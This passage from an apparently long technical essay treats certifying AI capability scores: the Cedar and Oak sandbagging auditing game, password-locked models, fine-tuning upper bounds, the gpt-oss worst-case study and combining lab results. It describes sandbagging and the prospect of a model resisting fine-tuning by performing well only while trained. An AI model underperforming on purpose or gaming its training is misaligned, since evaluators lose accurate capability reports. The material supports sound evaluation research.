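Much of the error came from prompting. Cedar gained less from the prompts than Yew did, and less than the ordinary 8B model that Cedar had learned to imitate. Prompts unrelated to the task raised some innocent models' scores by as much or more. The team also struggled to run each combination of prompt, model and task enough times to separate real gains from luck, which is the selection problem again. An issuer who treated the best score from this search as Cedar's limit would probably have missed most of a 27-point hidden ability.

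The result has some limits as evidence about certificates. The team was trying to classify models, whereas an issuer wants to find a model's highest score. To win, the team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every innocent model, and Taylor and colleagues think this probably led it to exaggerate its probabilities. One team and so few models are also too little data to calculate a general failure rate.

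The team did have a warning about Cedar, because the deception probes gave clearly raised readings on it across many tests, more consistently than on any other model. But the probes also fired on harmless habits such as double negatives, so the team did not trust them enough to act. An issuer should record such evidence next to a plateau, even when it can't turn that evidence into a score.

### What a plateau does support

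A plateau is stronger evidence when the same search has succeeded on models of known capability. Model R's lock hides 38 points, from 22% to 60%. The team that reached 58% without the password recovered 36 of them, or about 95%. If the same people then reach a plateau on an unaltered model, using the same number of hours and tokens, that is some evidence that the model can't score much higher.

How much it counts depends on the number of known models. Say that an issuer starts with a 20% suspicion that the unaltered model is hiding at least 10 points, and that the search never reports hidden ability where there is none. The search has found the ability in ten locked models out of ten. That is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that misses 26% of such cases. On that pessimistic figure, a plateau lowers the suspicion to

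0.20 × 0.26 / (0.20 × 0.26 + 0.80) ≈ 6%

If the search misses 90% of cases, the plateau lowers the suspicion only to about 18%.

This calculation assumes the unaltered model resembles the ten locked ones, and the auditing game shows how that assumption can fail. The blue team did fairly well in the trial game, which used simpler models. After 40 person-hours on transcripts and prompts, it had caught one of the two sandbaggers, become moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no innocent model. When Taylor and colleagues gave it harder models, it used largely the same methods, spent four times as many hours, and cleared Cedar.

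The type of task also matters. *The Elicitation Game* tested elicitation methods on models whose abilities were hidden behind a password. Some had an ordinary lock, and others had a tougher one made by circuit-breaking. Prompting brought out the real ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning brought out the coding ability hidden in the circuit-broken models. A team that has shown that its prompts work on multiple-choice questions therefore has little basis for trusting a plateau in scores on programming tasks. Prompting may not always work on multiple-choice questions either, since Cedar resisted it on a group of tests that included them.

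An issuer who wants to cite a plateau should mix known models of several kinds with the model under study, use the same type of task for all of them, and not tell the search team which is which. The certificate can then give the recovery rate for each kind beside the demonstrated score. If the search fails on one kind, the issuer can't use the plateau as evidence against hidden ability of that kind.

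## Using fine-tuning to bound capability from above

The password gives model R's issuer a lower limit of 56%, but neither the password nor a long search shows how much more the model could do. To find an upper limit, the issuer can fine-tune the model on the task and measure how far the score rises. If further training on good examples cannot raise the score above some figure u, prompts and tools almost certainly could not either, so the model's capability before fine-tuning is at most u.

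### The argument and its two premises

Let C be, as before, the best score that the permitted prompts and tools could bring out within the budget, and let F be the score after training. The argument is:

1. This kind of training brings out every ability that the permitted prompts and tools could bring out.
2. This particular run was long enough, and its examples varied enough, to do so.
3. So the trained model scores at least C, which means that C ≤ F.

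Both premises guard against training that misses something. Neither requires that the training teaches the model nothing. If m is the ability that the training missed and t the ability that it taught, both in percentage points, then

F = C − m + t

and C ≤ F holds exactly when m ≤ t. Suppose C is 60%. Training that misses 10 points and teaches nothing gives F = 50%, and the bound is false. Training that misses 10 points and teaches 15 gives F = 65%, and the bound is true by luck. Teaching can never make the bound false, but it can make it useless by pushing F far above C.

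More training makes the second premise more likely to hold but loosens the bound. With enough examples of a narrow kind of task, F may approach 100%, which is a valid but uninformative upper bound for any model. The issuer would like to stop after training has elicited all of the model's existing capability and before it has added much new capability, but can't identify that point from the score alone.

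The issuer can avoid this difficulty by certifying F as another demonstrated score, measured after a stated amount of training, because the certified quantity then includes whatever the model learns.

### Training that teaches

In the second phase of the auditing game, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. For each test, the team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task that was hard for the weaker model under study, and trained the weaker model on that transcript repeatedly.

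After training, Cedar always scored higher than it did with its password, and it gained most on the tests where it had been sandbagging most. The team raised its probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time before training any model on the capture-the-flag tasks, the only ones on which Oak underperforms, and lowered its probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%.

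Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one of those tasks after the game. Its score rose by 35 or 36 points (they give both figures), whereas the password raises it by only 13. A 35-point gain takes Oak from 28% to 63%, compared with 41% with the password and 56% for the original Llama model. If the password unlocks all of Oak's hidden capability, using the training gain to measure that capability would overestimate it almost threefold.

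The extra 22 points could have several causes. The password may leave part of the lock in place, or the demonstration may have taught Oak something. The team also inflated the result by keeping the training stage with the largest gain on the test itself, which is the same selection problem as choosing the luckiest of 50 prompts. With 78 tasks, a score near 63% has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The best of ten equally good stages would score about 8 points too high on average if their errors were independent, and about 4 points too high if their errors were as strongly correlated as those of the prompts in the earlier example. This error is on the safe side for an upper bound, and scoring the chosen stage on fresh tasks would remove it.

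Models that were not sandbagging also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so the team continued to suspect it. The ordinary 8B Llama model gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard, and it gained the same amount when the demonstration was a programming task instead. A programming example is unlikely to have taught it the answers to reasoning questions, so at least some of that gain probably came from a more general behavior, such as following the answer format.

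Training raised most models to nearly 100% on tic-tac-toe. The opponent is deterministic, so a model can succeed every time by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The resulting upper bound is true, but it doesn't show whether the model could play before training.

With training, the team classified two of the five models correctly, up from one. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, because detection requires explaining why a score rose. An issuer who only wants an upper limit doesn't need that explanation, and can tolerate score gains in models that weren't sandbagging as long as the limit stays low enough to be useful.

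### How little training is enough to elicit

A model with a hidden ability and a model without that ability can have the same score before fine-tuning and the same score after it. They may differ in how much they have to learn during training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this amount in bits.

Imagine sending the correct answers to the training questions, one at a time, to a colleague who has the questions and an identical copy of the model. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so expected answers are cheap and surprising ones are expensive. After each answer, both copies of the model train on it. The excess description length is

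EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits for answer i just before the model trains on it, and L is the average number of bits that the final model needs for an answer it has not seen. The sum measures how much of what was sent has become general predictive ability in the model.

In an invented example, two models start by guessing on four-option questions, at 2 bits per answer, and finish at 0.5 bits. One needs 2 bits for the first answer, 1 for the second and 0.5 from then on, so its EDL is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.75 bits, so its EDL is about 750 bits. The first model's small EDL suggests that it already had the ability and training only had to elicit it.

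Experiments support the idea. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably, and that a few bits in a single example often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance. The tests covered several model families and tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments linked the pattern to whether a model already had relevant knowledge.

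*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited the number of parameters that training could change. Adjusting between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. An issuer could use such a limit to restrict how much the model can learn from training.

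Tic-tac-toe shows why a small amount of information isn't proof of elicitation. The player who moves first makes at most five moves, which can be chosen in at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 ways, so a demonstration of them carries less than 10 bits. That is enough to teach a complete winning or drawing sequence to a model that has never understood the game. Donoway and colleagues also use toy models to show that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind a task, and that learning the answer format separately produces an early improvement. An issuer should therefore also compute EDL for a control model, and should use only tests that a short memorised answer can't pass.

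Reinforcement learning complicates the distinction between eliciting a capability and teaching it. The model receives no solutions, only marks for its own attempts, but each right-or-wrong mark can carry up to one bit. A run with tens of thousands of attempts could in principle pass on far more than the 750 bits in the example.

Whether training elicits an ability or creates it also depends on how the certificate defines capability. Suppose a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts before reinforcement learning and nearly every time afterwards. If the budget allows 1,000 attempts and a program that recognises a correct answer, the model could already solve the task and the training elicited the ability. If the budget allows only one attempt, most of the improvement is new capability.

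### Training that misses ability

An upper limit below a model's true capability is worse than one too far above it, because readers will take it as evidence that the model is weaker than it is. To measure how often training fails to bring out a model's full capability, Greenblatt and colleagues used it to try to unlock their own password-locked models without the password.

On tasks that need long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 were little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. An issuer who trained on four multiple-choice questions and saw no improvement would therefore have too little data to set an upper bound. Toy models locked from the start of training needed two to four times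 as many examples as models locked afterwards.

When the locked models were fine-tuned on demonstrations from a weaker 7B model, they outperformed that model but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not fix this. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier version of the model.

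Even correct demonstrations can fail to fully recover a hidden ability. On a task that involved explaining the mistake in a piece of code, training on reference explanations never raised the locked model to the score it reached with the password, probably because it could not imitate them well. Training on answers from the strong model it had learned to copy closed nearly all of the gap. An outsider without the password would not have those answers, so the best training examples were available only to someone who already knew about the hidden ability.

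For the most capable models, good demonstrations may not exist, because people cannot demonstrate a task they cannot do. Taylor and colleagues add that training on another model's transcripts may disrupt the reasoning style a model has developed. An issuer can then use reinforcement learning instead, if someone can grade the results.

Reinforcement learning depends on the model occasionally succeeding by luck. In one method Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the model makes 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds and trains on the best 64 from each round. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success in the first round is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴⁰, or about 47%, and later rounds can build on it. If one in a million succeeds, the chance of any success in all 32,000 attempts is about 3%, so there will almost certainly be nothing to reinforce. Consistent with this, the method recovered most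 of the hidden ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one, and recovered nothing from a model that had learned to produce random text.

The upper limit also depends on which tasks the issuer trains on. After training on one science question, Cedar gained 17 points on the capture-the-flag tasks and 41 at tic-tac-toe. Oak gained 7 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard after training on an example from it, but nothing on capture the flag. An issuer who trained Oak only on reasoning would have put its upper limit on capture the flag near 28%, although Oak scores 41% with the password alone. Greenblatt and colleagues had found much better transfer between subjects, even in models with a separate password for each subject, so good transfer in one locked model doesn't guarantee it in another. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't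 raise either sandbagger's score.

Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with its own goals might resist fine-tuning. It might perform well only when it recognises that it is being trained, or fail so consistently that reinforcement learning has no success to reward.

Even if the training is sound, F can fail to bound C when the fine-tuned model is tested with a weak harness. C is the best score over all permitted harnesses and budgets, so F has to come from a fine-tuned model with equally good tools. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 points apart because of the harness. If an issuer tested a fine-tuned model only under the weaker of two such harnesses, the model without fine-tuning might well score above F under the stronger one.

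Despite these failures, fine-tuning compares well with prompting. *The Elicitation Game* found that fine-tuning was the most effective method it tried on locked models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 models altered to suppress hazardous knowledge. They found that fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64 of the models, and a further set of attacks from AISI on 60, so it usually gave a conservative upper estimate of what prompts could bring out.

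On the original model, whose knowledge nobody had tried to suppress, the best prompt-based attack scored 75%, while the best method that changed the model's weights or activations scored 71%. The 4-point difference is small, but an upper bound should not be lower than a score reached by prompting, and most certificates would be about unaltered models like this one. An issuer should therefore make an easy check, comparing F with every score that anyone has reached by prompting and withdrawing the limit if one of them is clearly higher. Model R passes because its score after training, 71%, is higher than both the 60% reached with the password and the 58% reached by the search.

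### A worst-case estimate for gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI used the upper-bound argument to help decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, so its score as released is weak evidence of how capable a determined attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They then compared the fine-tuned model with other models instead of certifying a capability value.

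| Comparison | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| With OpenAI's o3, biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| With o3, biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average |
| With DeepSeek R1-0528 using a browser, the same SecureBio tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
| With gpt-oss before fine-tuning, professional capture-the-flag tasks | Slightly better, but within the confidence intervals |
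| With o3, cybersecurity tests | No better on any, and worse on the capture-the-flag tasks |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level in its safety framework, so the comparison supported the claim that gpt-oss was below that level too. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 has a sound logical shape. To show that one model is weaker than another, an evaluator needs an upper bound for the weaker one and a lower bound for the stronger one:

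C(gpt-oss) ≤ F(gpt-oss) < score of o3 ≤ C(o3)

It therefore doesn't matter that o3 had no matching round of fine-tuning, since more training could only have widened the gap. The other open-weight models weren't fine-tuned this way either, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates their worst-case capabilities. The real advantage of gpt-oss over them may therefore be smaller than the 3 to 5 points in the table. For a developer asking whether a release adds to existing risk, this error is a cautious one because it would overstate the added risk.

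The doubtful step is C(gpt-oss) ≤ F(gpt-oss). Wallace and colleagues say they might have fallen short of the maximum because their training data were limited and left out some skills, their tools were simple, and some harmful capabilities may depend on knowledge that only a different kind of training would supply.

The cybersecurity result is particularly hard to interpret. The small gain could mean either that gpt-oss had no further capability to elicit or that the training failed to elicit it. Wallace and colleagues favour the first explanation because the model never refused these tasks and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. They also tried several other techniques, none of which added more than four points. This is reasonable evidence, but it is another plateau, and the same two explanations could account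 for it. Applying the same training to a locked model of similar size would have shown whether the method could recover a hidden ability of this kind.

Training raised the biology score substantially, partly by stopping the model's refusals and partly by making it more capable. OpenAI didn't need to separate these effects for its question, because an attacker could also teach the model. An issuer certifying what the model could do as released would have had to distinguish the capabilities it already had from those added by training.

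### Correcting for teaching with a control model

One way to estimate t, the amount the training taught, is to give the same training to a control model. Because the control lacks the ability, any improvement in its score is an estimate of t.

Suppose, with invented figures again, that training on 2,000 examples takes model R to 71% on 400 fresh tasks. The same training takes the control from 20% to 27%. Subtracting the control's gain gives

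71 − (27 − 20) = 64%

Three measured scores contribute to the uncertainty. Their standard errors are about 2.3 points for the 71%, 2.2 for the 27% and 2.0 for the 20%. If they are independent, the standard error of the result is

√(2.3² + 2.2² + 2.0²) ≈ 3.8 points

The issuer can reduce this uncertainty by giving the control the same tasks before and after training and comparing the results task by task. If the control solved 40 tasks it had previously failed and failed 12 it had previously solved, its 7-point gain would have an uncertainty of 1.8 points, and the total uncertainty would fall to about 2.9 points.

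The 64% is an estimate of C, not a bound, because model R may not learn the same amount as the control. A stronger model may learn more from the same examples, since it already has the skills the new material builds on. Scores at intermediate stages can give some sign of whether this is happening.

| Training examples | Model R | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 20% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% |
| 16 | 61% | 22% |
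| 2,000 | 71% | 27% |

Model R's jump after one example looks like elicitation, because the control's score hardly changes. Between 16 and 2,000 examples, model R gains 10 points and the control gains 5. If teaching explains all of both gains, model R learned twice as much as the control, and 64% is too high. But Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to unlock multiple-choice answers, so part of the late rise could be slow elicitation of hidden ability.

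Model R may also learn less than the control, because it has fewer tasks left to learn. The control began with 80% of the tasks unsolved and gained 7 points, or about 9% of what remained. If every model learns that same share of its unsolved tasks, a model would need a starting score of about 68% to reach 71%, and the estimate of 64% is too low. The issuer can't tell from one control which rule is right. With several controls of different strengths, it could see how the gain changes with the starting score.

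The issuer of a locked model can also fine-tune it with the password present throughout training and testing. If the unlocked model R rose from 60% to 69%, the 9-point gain could not have come from removing the lock, unless the password had left the model partly locked. The gain might still include ability that ordinary under-elicitation had hidden, as well as ability that fine-tuning taught. This comparison isn't possible with an unaltered model, because it has no lock.

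Even if the issuer knew exactly how much the training had taught, subtracting it would not give an upper bound. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

C = (F − t) + m

so F − t equals C only if the training missed nothing, and is otherwise below it. Suppose the training taught model R 7 points and missed 5. C is then 71 − 7 + 5 = 69%. The uncorrected 71% is still a valid upper bound, while the corrected 64% is 5 points too low. The taught points act as a margin against missed ability, and the correction removes that margin.

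For an upper limit, the uncorrected score is therefore safer. Its standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 400), or about 2.3 points, and the one-sided 95% limit is

71 + 1.645 × 2.3 ≈ 75%

The 95% covers only sampling error. The limit also assumes that the training missed no more ability than it taught, and the issuer can't attach a probability to that assumption from these scores alone. As with a plateau, the issuer can support the assumption by reporting how much hidden ability the same method recovers from locked models of several kinds. It can also train model R in several ways, for example with demonstrations and with reinforcement learning, and base the limit on the highest score. Even then, the limit depends on the issuer's skill at fine-tuning. An evaluator who trains the model better will exceed the limit and may seem to have taught the model a new ability, when the issuer had missed one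 that was already there.

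## Combining methods and laboratories into one value

The lower limit for a model's capability depends on how well one team searches, and the upper limit on how well one team trains. Other laboratories can check the result by measuring the same model. Similar scores from five laboratories deserve more trust than a score from one only if the five could have gone wrong in different ways.

### When agreement is evidence

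In the earlier example, a search that misses 26% of hidden abilities found nothing in an unaltered model, which lowered the issuer's suspicion from 20% to about 6%. If three laboratories run searches that fail independently, all three will miss a hidden ability in 0.26³, or about 1.8%, of cases. If all three find nothing, the suspicion falls to about 0.4%. But if the three laboratories use the same prompts and miss the same cases, the second and third searches add nothing, and the suspicion stays at about 6%.

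The same holds for averages. If each of n laboratories has an error with standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard uncertainty of their mean is

u = σ √([1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n)

If each laboratory's error has a standard deviation σ of 5 points, the mean of five independent laboratories has an uncertainty of 2.2 points. If the errors of every two laboratories have a correlation ρ of 0.5, the uncertainty is 3.9 points, and adding more laboratories cannot reduce it below σ√ρ, or 3.5 points. Five such laboratories give the same uncertainty as 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred give the same uncertainty as slightly fewer than two.

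The results alone don't reveal the correlation. A shared error moves every result by the same amount, so the spread between laboratories reflects only the errors they don't share. The standard deviation between laboratories is σ√(1 − ρ), and laboratories that share more of their error therefore agree more closely.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, show that averaging can also mislead when the results measure different quantities. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no worked examples in the prompt, but trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen a lead of 6.4 points and hides the reversal. An issuer should therefore combine results only from laboratories that used the same definition, marking rule, budget and class of permitted methods. Within that class, the laboratories' methods should differ as much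 as possible.

### Which methods share their errors

Every method in the table depends on the choice of tasks and on the program that marks the answers. The last column lists further errors that some of the methods share.

| Method | What can go wrong | Direction of error | Errors shared with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and tool search | Nothing that the team tries brings out the ability | Low | Faults in the harness, which most other methods also use |
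| Fine-tuning | The training misses ability or teaches it | Low or high | Faults in the harness that tests the trained model |
| Estimating the probability of a full solution from its stages | The stages differ from the route the model would take | Often low | Everything that the search misses, at each stage |
| Prediction from other benchmarks or from scale | The model is unlike those behind the trend | Low or high | Under-elicitation of the models behind the trend |
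| Edits to internal activations | The team has no honest answers to fit the edit to, or the edit damages the model's writing | Often low | Lack of good examples, which also limits fine-tuning |

The third method is for tasks so long that a model may never finish one in a practical number of runs. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues divided such tasks into milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at each milestone, and combined the results into a probability of completing the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses one of their cases, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. The method put the upper limit on the probability of completing the task below 1 in 2,700.

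Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given an upper limit of about 8.6%, with the same confidence level and a uniform prior. The milestone limit is more than 200 times lower because of assumptions about the stages. The calculation treats the uncertainty about each stage as independent of the others. A broken tool or a sandbagging model could cause failure at all four stages, and the calculation would then count one fault four times. The prepared states may also differ from those an agent reaches by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

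Prediction seems more independent, because nobody has to elicit the ability being measured, but how much it helps depends on what the model hides. Oak, from the auditing game, underperforms only on capture-the-flag tasks, so its other scores would predict a better result there than it gets, and the gap would be a clue that it is underperforming. Cedar underperforms on many kinds of task, so a prediction from its other scores would also be too low. A prediction from the number of parameters would not be affected by Cedar's lock, but it would overrate Yew, the small model padded to look large.

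An issuer should combine results from different methods by taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, rather than averaging the results. Model R scored 58% after a search, 60% with its password and 71% after fine-tuning. The first two scores are lower bounds, and the third is an upper bound if fine-tuning added at least as much capability as it failed to elicit. The average of the three, 63%, therefore does not estimate any particular quantity, while the limits give a range from 56% to 75%.

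Picking the best of several 95% limits makes an error more likely. With three limits, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the issuer can calculate each limit at 98.3% confidence, which widens the range only slightly, to between 55% and 76%. These percentages cover only sampling error.

### Five laboratories test model R

When several laboratories use the same kind of method, statisticians normally do combine the results by averaging. The standard model is

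xᵢ = C + bᵢ + eᵢ

where xᵢ is the result from laboratory i, C the value they are all trying to measure, bᵢ that laboratory's own bias and eᵢ its sampling error. The model assumes that the biases average to zero over the population of laboratories.

In the invented example, five laboratories test model R without the password, each on its own sample of 400 tasks. They report 44, 49, 51, 57 and 58%, each with a standard error of 2.5 points.

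1. The mean is 51.8%.
2. The standard deviation of the five results is 5.8 points. Sampling error alone would produce about 2.5, so the laboratories differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain.
3. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves the between-laboratory standard deviation, √(5.8² − 2.5²), or about 5.2 points.
4. The standard error of the mean is 5.8/√5, or 2.6 points. With only five results, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, so it runs from 44.6 to 59.0%.

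If the analyst had ignored the differences between laboratories, the interval would have been 49.6 to 54.0%. The wider interval reflects the uncertainty better because it accounts for those differences, but it still excludes the 60% that model R scores with its password.

If all five laboratories used the same 400 tasks, an unusually hard set would lower every result together, and the spread between the results wouldn't show this error. If about 2.3 of the 2.5 points come from the choice of tasks, the uncertainty of the mean rises from 2.6 to about 3.5 points for anyone generalising beyond those tasks.

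Ranking the laboratories by their distance from the consensus is also misleading. The laboratory that found 58% searched most thoroughly and came within 2 points of the password score, but it is 6.2 points from the consensus. The laboratory that found 49% missed 11 points of known ability but is only 2.8 points from the consensus.

### Errors that all point the same way

The standard model fails here because it assumes that biases cancel out. A laboratory that searches badly reports too low a score, but there is no matching way for it to search too well. If no answers have leaked and nobody has fine-tuned the model, a more accurate description is

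xᵢ = C − uᵢ + eᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0

where uᵢ is the shortfall of laboratory i. The average of many laboratories then approaches C − ū, where ū is their mean shortfall. If C for model R is 60%, the five shortfalls are roughly 16, 11, 9, 3 and 2 points. Their mean is 8.2, which is exactly how far the consensus falls below 60%.

With 100 laboratories of the same quality, this problem would be worse in one respect, because the standard error would shrink to about 0.6 points and the interval would narrow around 52%. The spread of results measures how much the shortfalls vary but not their average size, so laboratories that all missed the same 20 points would agree almost perfectly.

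*Cybench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that rates cybersecurity tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. The paper's agents solved tasks rated at up to 11 minutes, while the US and UK AI institutes' agents solved one rated at 75 minutes. The paper's agents had limited memory and 15 steps per run, whereas the institutes allowed 100 steps. These conditions differed too much for a fair comparison of the laboratories, so an issuer has reason not to average their results. An average would combine the 75-minute result, which shows what models could do, with the 11-minute result, which mostly reflects the set-up.

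### Lead before clean laboratories

Chemists made a shared, one-sided error of this kind when they measured traces of lead. For much of the twentieth century, their reagents, glassware and laboratory air contained lead that contaminated the samples. This made their results too high, whereas under-elicitation makes capability results too low. The amount of contamination varied between laboratories, and averaging their results gave the true value plus the mean contamination.

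The geochemist Clair Patterson encountered the problem while measuring lead in minerals to work out the age of the Earth. His early results were far too high, and he traced the excess lead to his surroundings. He then built a laboratory with filtered air and purified reagents at the California Institute of Technology, and in 1956 he published an age of about 4.55 billion years. He later took the same precautions when measuring lead in seawater, ice and food, and found far less natural lead than most chemists had reported.

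The error concealed how much canning raised the lead in tuna. In 1980 Dorothy Settle and Patterson reported 0.3 nanograms of lead per gram in fresh albacore and 1,400 in albacore from cans sealed with lead solder. An official laboratory had reported 400 for fresh fish and 700 for canned. Canning appeared to less than double the lead in the laboratory's results, but to raise it more than 4,000-fold in Settle and Patterson's.

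Patterson's low values would have been outliers in a vote among laboratories, but he supported them with evidence that didn't depend on how many others agreed. He ran the whole procedure without a sample and measured the lead that appeared anyway. He also added a known amount of lead with an unusual mix of isotopes to the sample, so that he could calculate the original amount from the mixture.

For an issuer, a control model plays the part of the empty run, and a password-locked model plays the part of the known addition.

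### Checking a consensus against an independent value

The consensus among laboratories in a chemical proficiency test can be wrong. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, warn that if most participants are biased, the unbiased ones may get extreme scores.

Thompson and colleagues nevertheless defend consensus values. In their long experience, these values are usually very close to reliable reference values, and the whole group is rarely biased unless it is small and uses the same method. This is the best argument for averaging, but it depends on chemists' ability to calibrate against certified materials and measure how much of the metal they recover. AI evaluators have no certified models to calibrate against. They are also few and often share software, so they are close to the exception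 that Thompson and colleagues describe.

The protocol also contains a procedure for deciding whether a consensus is usable. Here it is for the five results on model R, if the organiser has set σₚ, the standard deviation that suits the purpose of the test, at 4 points:

1. Remove invalid results and extreme outliers, such as those more than 50% away from the median. All five results stay.
2. Compare the spread with 1.2σₚ, which is 4.8 points. The results have a standard deviation of 5.8, so the organiser can't simply adopt the average.
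3. Smooth the results into a curve, by replacing each one with a small bell curve of width 0.75σₚ and adding these together. The curve for model R has two peaks of almost equal height, near 50% and 57%.
4. Choose one peak only if independent information shows that it is the right one. Otherwise, abandon the consensus and give the participants no scores.

Five results are too few to prove two groups of laboratories exist, but the peaks are a reason to look at how the laboratories worked. The password supports the upper peak for model R, but if an unaltered model had the same results, the organiser would probably have to stop at the fourth step.

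The consensus for model R also fails a simpler check. Thompson and colleagues advise against issuing scores without a warning if the squared uncertainty of the assigned value is more than a tenth of σₚ². Here the squared uncertainty is 6.7, and a tenth of σₚ² is 1.6. With the same spread between laboratories, an organiser would need at least 22 laboratories to pass. Under the protocol, a consensus from fewer than about 15 participants is weak in any case.

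Robust averages, which chemists use to limit the influence of outliers, give less weight to results far from the centre, on the assumption that most laboratories are about right. If most laboratories fall short of a model's full capability, a robust average may give too little weight to the best result.

In ISO 13528, ISO has a separate clause on comparing an assigned value with an independent reference value. For model R, the reference is the password score of 60%, with a standard uncertainty of 2.4 points. The difference from the consensus is 8.2 points, and its uncertainty is

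√(2.4² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.5 points

The difference is about 2.3 times its uncertainty, which is too large to attribute comfortably to chance. In chemistry, either value could be wrong. But model R is a locked model that actually solved 60% of the tasks, so the consensus is too low unless the tasks or the marking differed. The issuer should base the certificate on the password score and treat the consensus as information about the laboratories.

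### What to do without a password

An unaltered model has no password, so its issuer can rely only on the laboratories' results. Several remedies account for one-sided error, but each has its own weakness.

The simplest method is to take the highest result. If shortfalls are never negative, the laboratory with the highest score probably has the smallest shortfall. But the highest of several scores is also likely to be inflated by chance, as is the score from the best of several prompts. Adjusting for the selection of the highest of five scores reduces the lower 95% limit for the 58% result from 54% to about 52%.

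A more serious weakness is that one faulty laboratory can determine the value. If the team with the highest score let answers leak into its prompts, the other four teams' results can't correct the error. The issuer must therefore check the transcripts behind the highest score for cheating before using it, and even a valid score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

A stochastic frontier model is meant to estimate how much capability even the best laboratory missed. The economists Dennis Aigner, Knox Lovell and Peter Schmidt proposed such a model in 1977 to estimate the most that firms could produce from given inputs. It separates ordinary noise, which can be positive or negative, from inefficiency, which can only reduce output. Applied to laboratories, it is the model with uᵢ above plus an assumption about how the shortfalls are distributed. The issuer can measure the spread of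 the shortfalls and use this assumption to infer their mean.

The five results give quite different answers under different assumptions. The between-laboratory standard deviation is 5.2 points in each case.

| Assumed distribution of shortfalls | Mean shortfall | Estimate of C |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential: small shortfalls are the most common, with a long tail of large ones | 5.2 points | 57.0% |
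| Half-normal: the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero | 6.9 points | 58.7% |
| Gamma with shape 4: nearly every laboratory misses a fair amount | 10.5 points | 62.3% |

Five results are too few to show which assumption is right. With hundreds of laboratories, the shape of the distribution would provide some evidence, but no field of AI testing has that many. The frontier also can't reveal a shortfall that all laboratories share. If each of them misses a further c points, the estimate is C − c, with no sign of the error.

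The third remedy is to test the laboratories on models of known capability first. Suppose the five laboratories have already tested several locked models and have fallen short of the password scores by an average of 13, 14, 6, 5 and 1 points. The issuer can add each laboratory's average shortfall to its new result. Unlike a weighted average that favours the laboratories with the smallest shortfalls, this correction can give a value above the highest uncorrected result. The corrected results are 57, 63, 57, 62 and 59%, with a mean of 59.6%. Their standard deviation is 2.8 points, close to the 2.5 expected from sampling, so the laboratories' usual shortfalls explain most of the disagreement.

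This is the only remedy that uses outside evidence of how large the shortfalls are, and it also gives evaluation teams the independent proof of competence they have lacked. It works if a laboratory misses about as much on the new model as it did on the locked ones. Nobody has shown that this generally holds, and recovery rates differ greatly even between two builds of password-locked model. If a laboratory is better at breaking locks than at testing unaltered models, adding its small measured shortfall to an unaltered model's score will give too low an estimate. The correction can also be too large if the unaltered model has less hidden capability than the locked ones did.

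| Way of combining the five results | Value for model R | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 51.8% | Too low by the mean shortfall |
| Highest result | 58% | Luck, or one laboratory's mistake, can set the value |
| Stochastic frontier | 57 to 62% | Depends on an assumption that few results can test |
| Correction from known models | 59.6% | Shortfalls on locked models may not carry over |

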